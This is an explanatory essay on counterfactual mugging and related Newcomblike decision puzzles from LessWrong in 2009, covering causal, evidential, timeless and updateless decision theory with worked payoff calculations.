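# Counterfactual mugging and other decision puzzles posed on LessWrong in 2009

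## Why would a rational agent be left in the desert?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Vladimir Nesov posted it on the web forum LessWrong in March 2009. In it, an honest and very accurate predictor asks you for money after you have lost a coin toss. Contributors to the forum spent much of that year on related puzzles, all involving someone who can predict your choice before you make it. They belong to a family usually called Newcomblike problems, in which part of your payoff depends on a prediction of your choice or on something else that mirrors it. Three of these problems predate LessWrong: Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, and a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

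The forum was only weeks old when Nesov posted. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. The main contributors there were Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the theory of artificial intelligence. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for a new community blog, where users wrote posts and comments and voted on them. Yudkowsky (2009), in *About Less Wrong*, gave its purpose as "refining the art of human rationality".

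Yudkowsky argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (January 2008) that rational agents should win, and the essay set the theme for much of what followed. On this view, if one way of deciding reliably leaves people poorer than another, purely because of the choices it leads them to make, it is not the rational way to decide.

### Newcomb's problem

A superintelligence named Omega sets two boxes in front of you and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Omega put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that you would one-box. In Yudkowsky's telling, people have watched Omega play 100 times, and it has predicted correctly every time. Omega became the forum's standard predictor, honest about the rules and almost always right.

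The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969 (Yudkowsky, *Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010). Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) that Newcomb would just take box B and saw no point in fighting "a God-like being". Benford also quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer perfectly obvious, but people seem to split almost evenly over what it is.

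The two camps correspond to two rules of choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, meaning the probability-weighted average payoff. Omega has already gone, so nothing you do can affect the contents of box B. If *q* is your probability that the box is full, taking box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Your act cannot change *q*, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

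Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything you know. If you learned that you were about to take only box B, you would infer that it almost certainly held a million dollars, but if you learned that you were about to take both boxes, you would infer that box B was almost certainly empty. So under EDT you should one-box.

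One-boxing pays better on average even with a poor predictor. Suppose Omega is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. One-boxers average *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. These are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, so the break-even accuracy is 50.05%. *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, a LessWrong post, gives the same figure. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

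Defenders of CDT accept this arithmetic but deny that it bears on the choice. The averages compare people whom Omega judged differently, and someone already facing the boxes cannot change that judgement. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay quotes a well-known version of this reply from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who leaves it and becomes a millionaire. Rachel may well wish she were the type to refuse the money. Joyce argues that she is then wishing for Irene's options, and can still think that anyone, of either type, should take the $1,000.

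Yudkowsky answered that Omega rewards only the choice. Paying people for carrying a certain gene would be unfair, and so would paying only those who chose by some peculiar procedure. But Omega pays anyone who takes only box B, however they decide, so Rachel envies Irene only for a choice she could have made herself. Joyce would dispute the last step, because by the time Rachel chose, she could no longer get the million.

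EDT also has an awkward case. In the version that Yudkowsky gives in 2010, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing helps either way, yet learning that someone has decided to chew is bad news, because most chewers carry the gene. A straightforward application of EDT therefore has you avoid the gum and lose the protection, while CDT gives the sensible answer. Some philosophers reply with the "tickle defence", which argues that an EDT agent would chew after all, but its proponents believe that it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Both theories go wrong in the hitchhiker case, whereas Newcomb's problem and the gum case leave room to hope that one of the theories,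 or some blend of them, is right.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky (2009) told the story on LessWrong that July, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. You are in the desert, running out of water and soon to die, when a driver stops. You and the driver are both perfectly selfish and ideally rational. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is extremely good at reading faces. He will take you to town if it is in his interest, and he asks whether you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you get there. You would like to say yes and mean it, but you realise that once you are in town you will no longer have a motive to pay. You say yes anyway, and Ekman sees that you are lying and drives off.

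Parfit's original version is milder. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined breaking down in a desert at midnight and promising the only other driver a great reward, payable on reaching home. The driver has no special skill, but the traveller cannot lie without a blush or tone of voice revealing it. The traveller is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for a person who never does what they believe will be worse for them. The driver does not believe the promise, and the traveller spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that the traveller cannot escape the problem by deciding on the spot to keep the promise. A person who is never self-denying knows that they will not pay, because paying will be worse for them once they are home, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

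The failure of CDT is easiest to follow backwards from the cash machine. Suppose an agent that follows CDT has reached town. The ride is over, and nothing the agent does now can put it back in the desert. Paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses. At the roadside some hours earlier, the same agent knows which rule it follows and can work out that it will refuse. It cannot honestly say that it will pay, so Ekman reads this in its face and leaves it to die, even though it has applied CDT correctly at every step.

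An EDT agent also refuses to pay, although in the desert it would be excellent news that it will later do so. By the time it reaches town it has updated, meaning that it has revised its probabilities after an observation and given zero probability to the possibilities which the observation rules out. It can see the streets around it, so its probability of having been rescued is 1 whether it pays or refuses. Paying would bring no further good news and would cost $100, so the agent refuses, and it can foresee this while it is still in the desert. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online reference work, sets out the reasoning for both theories and concludes that both agents are left in the desert. EDT favours one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem only because box B is closed, so one-boxing is still good news about what the box contains.

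The result holds even if Ekman's skill is quite modest. If travellers value their lives at $1,000,000 and Ekman classifies them correctly with probability *p*, whether or not they would pay, then a traveller who would pay averages *p* × $999,900 and one who would refuse averages (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. The payer does better when *p* is above 50.0025%.

One reader of the July post asked whether the traveller could make a contract. Another proposed handing over a credit card and promising to reveal the PIN at the cash machine, and someone suggested knocking the driver off his bike. The first two, if they work, do so by changing the payoffs. If a court will enforce the contract, refusing to pay in town causes a lawsuit, so a CDT agent pays to avoid it. The puzzle assumes that no such device exists. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, written a month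 later, lists the conditions: nobody can force the agreement, both parties are strictly selfish, and the choice has no knock-on effects. Arbital's version rules out a lawsuit by having the driver say he does not want the bother of a small claims court.

After one commenter called it convenient that the card was there to hand over, the discussion turned to the "least convenient possible world", the forum's name for a scenario with all the loopholes closed. The retort was that such a world is nothing like the real one, so lessons from it are worthless. That objection is fair if the story is meant as advice to travellers. It is much weaker if the story is meant to test a general rule of choice, because one clear failure shows that the rule is not general.

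A sense of honour would also save most people. They would pay because they had promised, and the driver would see that they meant it. Arbital's entry grants this, then asks whether you would still survive if you were an ideal selfish agent. Someone who would rather lose $100 than break a promise still prefers to pay at the cash machine, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying and there is no puzzle. The puzzle returns if the fare is more than keeping the promise is worth to that person.

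Another reader asked whether the hitchhiker problem was essentially the same as the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. An eccentric billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before you are due to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this at midnight, it seems you cannot form the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes dynamic choice problems as difficulties that arise because a person's choices are spread out over time, and both stories fit that description.

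The reply in the thread was that the two puzzles are very similar but differ in focus. Kavka's is about whether a person can intend something while also intending to change their mind, and Parfit's is about another person's prediction. The difference matters if intentions can be temporary. A pill that produced a sincere intention at midnight and wore off by noon would earn Kavka's million without anyone having to drink the toxin. But the driver wants to predict whether you will actually pay, and in Arbital's version he may ask whether you are trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another in the city.

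### A box you can see into

Yudkowsky's July post at first credited Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) with the coin-toss puzzle that Nesov had posted. According to a correction, the book contains a related dilemma, a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is also transparent. Box B holds the million only if Omega predicts that you will take only box B whether it appears full or empty, and Omega has a 1% error rate.

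Suppose that you look and see the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason as before. EDT now recommends it too, since you can see that the box is full and neither choice would be better news about its contents. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000, and taking one gets you $1,000,000. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker, with the full box in place of the ride and the $1,000 in place of the fare.

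On average, though, one-boxing pays more. Someone who always one-boxes finds $1,000,000 in box B in 99 games out of 100, for an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who always two-boxes finds box B empty in 99 games out of 100 and collects $1,000 each time. In the remaining game, Omega fills box B by mistake and the player collects $1,001,000, so the average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

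You see the box before you choose, so your choice can depend on what you see. A policy is a complete plan for what you would do in each possible situation, and there are four policies here. The table gives the average payoff of each under two wordings of the problem. The first is the wording in Yudkowsky's correction. In the second, which is narrower and more common in later discussion, Omega asks only what you would do if you saw a full box. Omega errs 1% of the time in both.

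| Policy | Million only if you would one-box in both cases | Million only if you would one-box on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $10,990 | $990,010 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $10,010 | $10,010 |

Under the wider wording, you will usually find a million only if you are also willing to take a box you can see is empty and leave $1,000 behind, which you will have to do in one game out of a hundred. Under the narrower wording, you don't need to be willing to do this, so the best policy is to take the $1,000 whenever the box is empty. The narrower wording is also closer to the hitchhiker problem, where the driver cares only about what the traveller would do after arriving in town.

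The error rate keeps the question meaningful. If Omega were infallible, a two-boxer would never see a full box. Anyone who saw one and considered taking both would have to work out the consequences of something that cannot happen, and EDT in particular would require a probability conditional on an event of probability zero. With a 1% error rate, a two-boxer occasionally sees a full box because Omega has made a mistake.

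Transparent boxes also invite an objection about spite. Someone who wants only to prove Omega wrong could adopt the policy in the last row of the table, two-boxing if the box is full and one-boxing if it is empty. If Omega's rule were to fill the box whenever it predicts that you will end up one-boxing, this policy would make either prediction false. Drescher's wording avoids this problem because Omega has to predict a policy. The spiteful agent would not one-box in both cases, so Omega can correctly leave the box empty, and the agent takes it and gets nothing. The policy in the third row raises the opposite difficulty under the simple rule, since a full box and an empty box would each confirm the matching prediction, and the rule doesn't determine which prediction Omega should make. Drescher's questions about the full box and the empty one both have definite answers for that policy too.

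*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that Omega may make its prediction by simulating you, and that you may be inside the simulation when you look at the box. Your choice could then still help determine what the real box contains, so followers of both CDT and EDT would have a reason to one-box and would end up rich. This argument helps the two theories only when the predictor runs simulations, which Ekman does not do.

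### Binding yourself in advance

Followers of CDT can handle all three puzzles if they can precommit early enough, binding themselves in advance to an act that they might not want to perform when the time comes. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay notes that even causal decision theorists agree that you should precommit to one-boxing if you can do it before Omega examines you, because your commitment then causes box B to be full. A CDT traveller at the roadside would likewise want a device that forced the later payment. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper uses precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum case. A CDT agent has good reason to precommit to one-boxing but no reason to precommit to avoiding gum, since avoiding gum does not affect the gene.

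Yudkowsky treated the wish to precommit as a sign of a bad decision rule. A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not want to replace it with another. An agent who follows CDT and expects to depend on drivers like Ekman would rather be an agent who pays, so CDT fails this test. EDT also fails it in the hitchhiker's case. Yudkowsky cared about the test because he was thinking about AI programs that can rewrite their own code and so could precommit easily. One commenter on the July post doubted that this would work, since an agent that could modify itself in the desert could also undo the change in town. Another replied that the agent could adopt code that would provably never lead to the new trait being removed.

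Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, called the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best". One problem is that a precommitment can come too late. His post on meta-circular decision theory considers a CDT agent that revises its own decision rule at seven in the morning. The agent will arrange to one-box whenever its new code can affect Omega's prediction. If Omega examined it before seven, the revision can't affect the prediction, so the agent will still two-box in that game. A traveller would be in the same position if the driver had made up his mind before their conversation began.

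Parfit drew a different conclusion from the desert case. *Reasons and Persons* examines the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. Parfit calls the theory indirectly self-defeating, because people who never deny themselves anything can end up worse off as a result. He denies that this makes it fail on its own terms, because it also implies that such people should become trustworthy if they can. On this view, it may be rational to make yourself someone who will act irrationally, but paying the driver is still irrational. A commenter on the July post found the same position in "Rationality, Dispositions, and the Newcomb Paradox", a 1997 article in *Philosophical Studies*. The article concludes that choosing one box is never rational, but that rational agents will usually do it because they have rationally adopted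 the disposition to do so.

The two sides agree about which travellers get home but disagree about whether paying the driver is rational. Parfit's position needs no new theory of choice, whereas Yudkowsky's needs a rule that recommends paying at the cash machine without relying on a prior commitment. In July 2009 he said that he had such a rule for the hitchhiker and for Newcomb's problem, which he tentatively called timeless decision theory, but not for Nesov's coin.

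## Should you pay Omega after the coin has gone against you?

Omega comes to you and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Your choice affects nothing else. Nesov (2009) asked in *Counterfactual Mugging* whether paying could count as "winning", which Yudkowsky had made the mark of a rational agent.

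Before the toss, the deal is very good for someone who would pay. They lose $100 half the time and gain $10,000 the other half, for an average gain of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950. Someone who would refuse gets nothing either way. But by the time Omega asks for the $100, the coin has landed and paying can no longer win the $10,000.

Paying is the better policy as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time. Suppose it is right about you with probability *p*, whether you would pay or refuse. If you would pay, you average $5,000 × *p* − $50. If you would refuse, you collect $10,000 only when the coin lands heads and Omega wrongly expects you to pay, so you average $5,000 × (1 − *p*). The two averages are equal at *p* = 0.505. At 60% accuracy, payers average $2,950 and refusers $2,000.

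Parfit's hitchhiker also has to pay after the fact, but the ride has already saved his life, while someone who pays Omega gets nothing. Nesov told a commenter that he had designed counterfactual mugging so that the decision he thought correct would look like losing. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, for the same reasons as in Parfit's hitchhiker. LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging gives the same verdicts.

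In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a precursor to Nesov's puzzle from Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A later comment on Nesov's post brought it to the forum's attention. Every day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin to any traveller who would have given a penny to a beggar. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximise your expected utility as of now, and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. But his traveller is out on the road every day and can hope to meet a god tomorrow, a hope that Nesov's version removes.

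### What Nesov ruled out

If you knew about the game in advance, you could precommit to paying Omega by signing a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you don't pay. Nesov therefore specified that you first hear of the game when Omega tells you how the coin landed.

One of the first commenters said the answer depended entirely on whether there would be more rounds, since the $100 would then be an investment. Nesov replied that Omega leaves your galaxy straight after the transaction, and he added to the post that you will never see Omega again. He also doubted that repetition would make the difference people expected, because Omega predicts each choice afresh and does not punish an earlier refusal. Someone answered that you will probably reason next time as you reason now. Refusing today is therefore a sign you will make about $0 a round, and paying is a sign you will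 make about $4,950.

Nesov's postscript also rules out an appeal to the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the toss were a quantum event, you could pay for the benefit of another you in the heads branch, who really receives $10,000. Nesov therefore made the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in all but a negligible share of the branches. When a commenter raised the idea of the other self again in 2013, another replied that uncertainty can simply be ignorance of an outcome that was nearly fixed, in which case there is hardly any other self to benefit.

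Some readers protested that a coin bound to land tails is not fair. The reply was that fairness here describes what you know about the coin. A remote digit of pi is fixed, but whether it is odd or even is as uncertain as a coin toss to anyone who has not worked it out. One reply added the condition that Omega must not have let its knowledge of the result influence its decision to offer the bet. If Omega offered the bet only when it foresaw tails, nobody would ever receive the $10,000, and every payer would lose $100. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a July 2009 post that called the puzzle the "biggest hornet's nest" its author had seen on the forum, again asked where the two 0.5s in the calculation came from.

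Given these exclusions, the puzzle tests whether a gain you know you missed can give you a reason to act. According to LessWrong's wiki, people generally agree that you should precommit to paying if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you haven't precommitted.

### The sort of person who pays

MBlume, a commenter in the 2009 thread, suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when the coin lands tails.

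A later reply pointed out that this wish proves little by itself. If the amounts were reversed, Omega would tell you that it would have given you $100 if you had been willing to give it $10,000 on tails. You would wish you had been willing, since you would be $100 richer. But with a fair coin that policy loses $4,950 on average, so nobody would choose it in advance. The argument for paying therefore has to rest on the odds before the toss, which opponents of paying think you should no longer use.

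MBlume ran into the same difficulty when he tried to state a general rule. His first attempt was to do whatever your past self would have precommitted to, given perfect knowledge. But he noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails and committed to refusing. He settled on the principle that "What would you do in situation X?" and "What would you like to precommit to doing in situation X?" should have the same answer. Another commenter replied that the second question has two answers. Before the toss, he would have wanted to be committed to paying, but given what he knew when Omega asked for the money, he would want to have been committed to refusing. He thought it most natural to use the information he actually had.

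Yudkowsky appealed to reflective consistency, writing in the thread that any agent that does not pay in situations like this will modify itself into one that does. That is true of an agent that thinks about such situations in advance, but one that first considers the matter after the coin lands tails has no incentive to modify itself unless it expects to play again.

One commenter thought that this gap did not matter to people reading the post, because Omega had not visited them yet and they could resolve in advance to pay. If *x* is the chance of ever meeting Omega, that resolution is worth *x* × $4,950, which is tiny but positive. Another commenter agreed, but calculated its value for someone who first considered the puzzle when Omega appeared. That person would lose $100 at once, so the resolution would be worth *x* × $4,950 − $100, where *x* is now the chance of another such game. This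 is positive only if *x* is above about 2%, and Nesov stipulated that there would be no other game.

### You may be the simulation

The person Omega asks for $100 may have something to gain after all. Omega might predict your choice by simulating you, telling the simulated person that the coin landed tails, and watching what they do. A commenter in 2009 argued that you cannot tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one, since both have the same thoughts and evidence.

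Let *s* be the probability you assign to being a simulation that Omega is consulting after the coin has landed heads. If you are, paying earns the real you $10,000, and nobody loses real money. If you are not, paying loses $100. Paying is better when *s* × $10,000 is more than (1 − *s*) × $100, which is true when *s* is above 1/101 (about 0.99%). If Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails, *s* is one half and paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure before the toss.

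On this argument, even a follower of CDT could pay, provided that they care about the real person's money when they are the simulated one. One reader said they would mainly want Omega to stop, since it would be creating and killing copies of them. Another was quite happy to be a temporary copy, and compared the situation to a program being copied onto 10,000 USB sticks that Omega then destroys.

Nesov replied to the first of them that Omega need not simulate a person. It might be able to calculate only your decision, perhaps just by checking which decision theory you follow. In that case *s* is zero and the argument gives you no reason to pay, though Omega's prediction may be just as accurate. The simulation argument therefore works only for some methods of prediction, and Nesov does not say in his puzzle which method Omega uses.

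### Now that the coin has landed

Several commenters accepted that the bet was worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but still refused to pay. One said that he would have agreed to the bet when the chances were 0.5 and 0.5, but that they were now 1 and 0. Another called Omega's request unreasonable because a precommitment has to come before the toss, and Omega was asking for a commitment afterwards. The person Omega asks also knows how the coin landed, which their earlier self did not. If rational people update on new information, it is irrational to keep acting as the earlier self would have wanted.

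The usual answer was that Omega does not require a formal precommitment. It predicts what you would do, so if you would decide to refuse on tails, you get nothing on heads, even if you have never thought about the matter. Yudkowsky wrote that a decision theory "should simply always do the thing that it would precommit to doing", without special cases. This explains why refusers do worse on average, but it doesn't show that someone who has seen tails loses anything by refusing. Joyce's defence of Rachel in Newcomb's problem is stronger here, because Rachel did not know what was in box B, while the person facing Omega knows how the coin landed.

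One reader in the thread proposed a variant in which Omega says that, had the coin landed heads, it would have killed you if you were someone who would refuse to pay on tails. He would pay in this variant but keep the $100 in Nesov's version. Nesov asked how he had chosen a threshold between $10,000 and his life. The question is a good one because in both cases you already know that the coin landed tails, so Omega will neither kill you nor give you the $10,000. Anyone who pays in the variant is giving weight to an outcome they know did not happen, and needs a reason not to do the same in Nesov's version. A refuser can avoid this problem only by keeping the $100 in both cases.

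Another objection concerned people rather than ideal agents. A commenter argued that we respond differently to a situation in front of us than to one we imagine at a distance, so our forecasts of our own choices are unreliable. This is a good reason to doubt the many readers who said they would pay, though it doesn't settle whether paying is right. Omega's prediction would also depend on what those readers would really do, not on what they said. One reader planned to play Omega with his friends and guessed that 59% of them would pay, some because they enjoyed random silliness, but he later admitted that he had never done it.

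### Can anything predict like that?

The most sceptical commenter in 2009 argued from Newcomb's problem that the whole family of puzzles rested on a confusion. Suppose you decide what you would do in every situation, and Omega then predicts your choice. If you cannot change your mind afterwards, one-boxing is the right choice under ordinary game theory. If you can, you should plan to one-box and then take both boxes, and Omega will be wrong. If Omega predicts even the change of mind correctly, then either you were never free to change your mind or the prediction depends on a later event, which violates causality.

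He also cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given (non-trivial) feature of behaviour, such as ever printing "pay". Someone replied that the theorem is about all possible programs, and that many particular ones are predictable. If you run on an ordinary computer and Omega has a copy of you, it can work out what you will do. Omega then bases its prediction on your program, which existed beforehand, so no cause has to run backwards in time.

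When told that Omega could be much less than perfect, the sceptic replied that a weak predictor is no easier to build than a strong one, because repeated predictions can raise any accuracy above 50% as high as you like. That is true only if the errors are independent, and if Omega misjudges your character, it may make the same mistake every time. Someone who decides by tossing a coin may defeat any predictor, but Omega's rules can deal with such people separately. Commenters noted that in Newcomb's problem Omega leaves box B empty for them. Nesov's puzzle needs only a predictor that is right somewhat more than half the time about the people it meets.

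### No-mega

Caspian proposed a "counterfactual anti-mugging". A being called No-mega, as trustworthy as Omega, describes Nesov's puzzle to you. Without asking you anything or offering you a choice, it predicts whether you would have paid if you had never met it and Omega had asked you for $100. If you would have refused, No-mega gives you $10,000. Otherwise you get nothing.

Caspian then imagined a magic box that produces No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*, and asked what you should precommit to before opening it. If you would pay Omega, you average (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and if you would refuse, you average *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. A commenter who did the calculation years later got 9/29, or about 0.31, because he set the payment at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.

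Yudkowsky answered that he would get No-mega's money only if No-mega's prediction was about what he would do *knowing about* No-mega. An agent that knew the box usually held No-mega would refuse Omega and collect No-mega's money. Nesov replied that you precommit to paying $100 only in the exact situation he described, not to anyone who asks, and that situation does not include No-mega. Someone else added that once Omega is standing in front of you, its existence is practically certain, while No-mega's remains very unlikely.

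The last of these replies is awkward for anyone who pays, because it dismisses No-mega by updating on Omega's arrival, while the case for paying depends on *not* updating on the coin. A later commenter asked why one should go back to the probabilities before the toss but not to those before Omega appeared. Another reader answered that the possibilities opposed to Omega may cancel out, since for every No-mega there could equally be a being that rewards payers. Nesov's reply avoids the difficulty by stipulating which predictor exists. This is enough to defend the puzzle as a test of decision rules, but not to show that a real person should resolve to pay, since that depends on which predictors they expect to meet.

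One commenter worried that a person disposed to pay Omega would also pay any con man who could pass for Omega. If con men always report tails, each encounter with one costs $100, while an encounter with the real Omega is worth $4,950 on average. Being disposed to pay therefore makes money on average if more than about 2% of those who make the offer are genuine.

### Fifteen lives

In MBlume's higher-stakes version, Omega asks you to murder 15 people, but might have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. One commenter said that of course he would do it. Another raised the stakes further, setting the destruction of this observable universe against the chance of ten others full of what humanity would want.

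One reply was that raising the stakes like this does not work, because if you believe that an honest superintelligence wants you to kill 15 people over a coin toss, you are more likely to be insane than right. Others called this a dodge, since the same reasoning would have you suspect insanity as soon as you met Omega, even if it only wanted $100, and would still leave open what to do if you are sane. The reply is a sound rule for people, because people do go insane and none have met Omega, but it does not address what an agent should do if it could be sure of the facts.

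One commenter then described a less convenient world, in which everyone knows Omega and has long seen it keep such promises, so believing the offer is no sign of madness. The commenter found the choice much less uncomfortable there, and concluded that part of what had felt like a purely ethical constraint was social. LessWrong's wiki credits Yudkowsky with the related point that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of their environment.

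Another commenter had said that he would pay the $100 as a matter of integrity, but that he would never have precommitted to murder. Nesov replied that nobody in the puzzle has made a promise, so the reason for paying has to come from the decision rule, and the rule should be the same whether the stakes are two cents or a trillion lives. A third participant pointed out that this argument works only if the person would have accepted the bet before the toss. Someone who would never stake 15 lives on a coin, whatever the prize, can consistently pay the $100 and refuse to kill.

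## Can a decision theory be written that pays?

Four months after Nesov's post, Yudkowsky listed the puzzle as an open problem in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. In his version, Omega asks you for $1,000 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the deal is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 to someone who would pay. Yudkowsky still held that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but he had no general theory that recommended it. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know, but he could not turn this into an algorithm.

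The post had at first credited the puzzle to Drescher's *Good and Real*, and in August Drescher joined the discussion to explain the resemblance. In one of the book's cases, you can see that the large box is empty, and Drescher argues that you should still leave the $1,000. In both this case and Nesov's puzzle, you give up a small sum for the sake of a larger one you would have received if a random event had gone differently. Drescher thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly.

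### Where timeless decision theory stops

Yudkowsky already had a theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), in which you choose as though you control the output of the computation that you share with any accurate predictor or copy of you. He explained the idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You may know exactly how both are built and still not know what they will display. But once you see 56,088 on one, you know what is on the other, although no signal has passed between them, because both displays depend on the same answer. Yudkowsky counted such answers as separate causes of events, and he treated your decision the same way, as the result of a computation that both you and Omega's model of you carry out.

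To evaluate an act, a TDT agent supposes that its computation outputs that act and recalculates everything that depends on the output. It leaves everything else as it has observed it. For each act *A* it adds up, over all outcomes *O*,

utility(*O*) × P(*O* would follow if this computation output *A*, given the rest of the universe)

and it picks the act with the highest total.

An agent following this rule pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver's decision depends on the output of the traveller's computation, so the traveller recalculates the driver's decision even after arriving in town. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that if the traveller had decided not to pay, the driver would have left him in the desert.

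In the mugging, Omega's prediction also depends on the agent's output, but the coin does not. The coin belongs to "the rest of the universe", so the agent holds it fixed on the losing side, where the agent saw it land. Omega's prediction affects the payout only when the coin lands the other way. The probability of that was 0.5 before the toss and is now 0, so the million adds nothing to the expected value of paying. Paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0, so a TDT agent refuses. One contributor noted that you could make a TDT agent pay by writing the other branch into its model of the world as something it cares about, though TDT doesn't require this.

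### Dai's program

On 13 August 2009, Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which proposed a rule that leaves out the updating. The rule became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program, *S*. Your input is a string containing all your memories and sensory data, and your output is your decision. The world is a larger program that runs *S* at certain points. If *S* gave a different output for some input, every world program that runs *S* on that input would go differently from there on. So would any program that contains something logically equivalent to *S*, such as an accurate model of it.

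You don't know which program the real world is, so *S* carries a list of all the world programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might run. In the simplest case, this amounts to a probability for each world and a utility for what happens in it. When an input arrives, *S* works out how all the worlds on its list would run for each output it could give, then gives the output with the highest expected utility. Dai left open how *S* should estimate the results when it can't calculate them exactly, and assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities.

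*S* uses its input only to identify which of its responses it is now choosing, never to lower the probability of a world. Dai's example was a short program for Nesov's puzzle, with heads as the losing side, as in Yudkowsky's version. The agent starts with $100. On heads, *S* chooses whether to pay the $100. On tails, the program adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that *S* would pay on heads. If Omega predicts correctly, the balances are as follows:

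| Response of *S* to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

*S* pays after receiving the input "heads". Nesov's readers had calculated the same $4,950 gap for the moment before the toss.

Dai gave a second example to show that an agent that never updates can still behave as though it learns. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability of red before each draw, with a score that rewards accuracy. Its best first answer is 5/10. If the first ball is red, its best second answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. The answer it gives after seeing a red ball affects its score only in worlds where the first ball was red, so it can ignore the other worlds when choosing that answer. In the mugging, the agent's answer on heads also affects the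 tails world, through Omega's prediction, and the two kinds of agent choose differently only in cases like this.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this approach policy selection and describes it as the first of two ideas behind UDT. It argues that an agent that chooses among policies will do at least as well as one that updates and then chooses an act, because it can choose the policy of acting as the updating agent would. That is true if you score agents across all the possibilities they started with. Someone who refuses to pay Omega objects to that way of scoring, so the argument can't settle the dispute.

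Dai gave Nesov the credit for the solution, and Nesov said that he had been advocating decisions without updating for months.

### Red rooms and green rooms

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai and said that people might have to accept the theory, because agents that expect counterfactual muggings will want to pay and Dai had found a simple algorithm that pays. The argument would hold unless someone found a simpler one that also pays. But he thought the theory had a very serious drawback in its implications for anthropic reasoning, which concerns what you can infer from the fact that you exist and see what you see.

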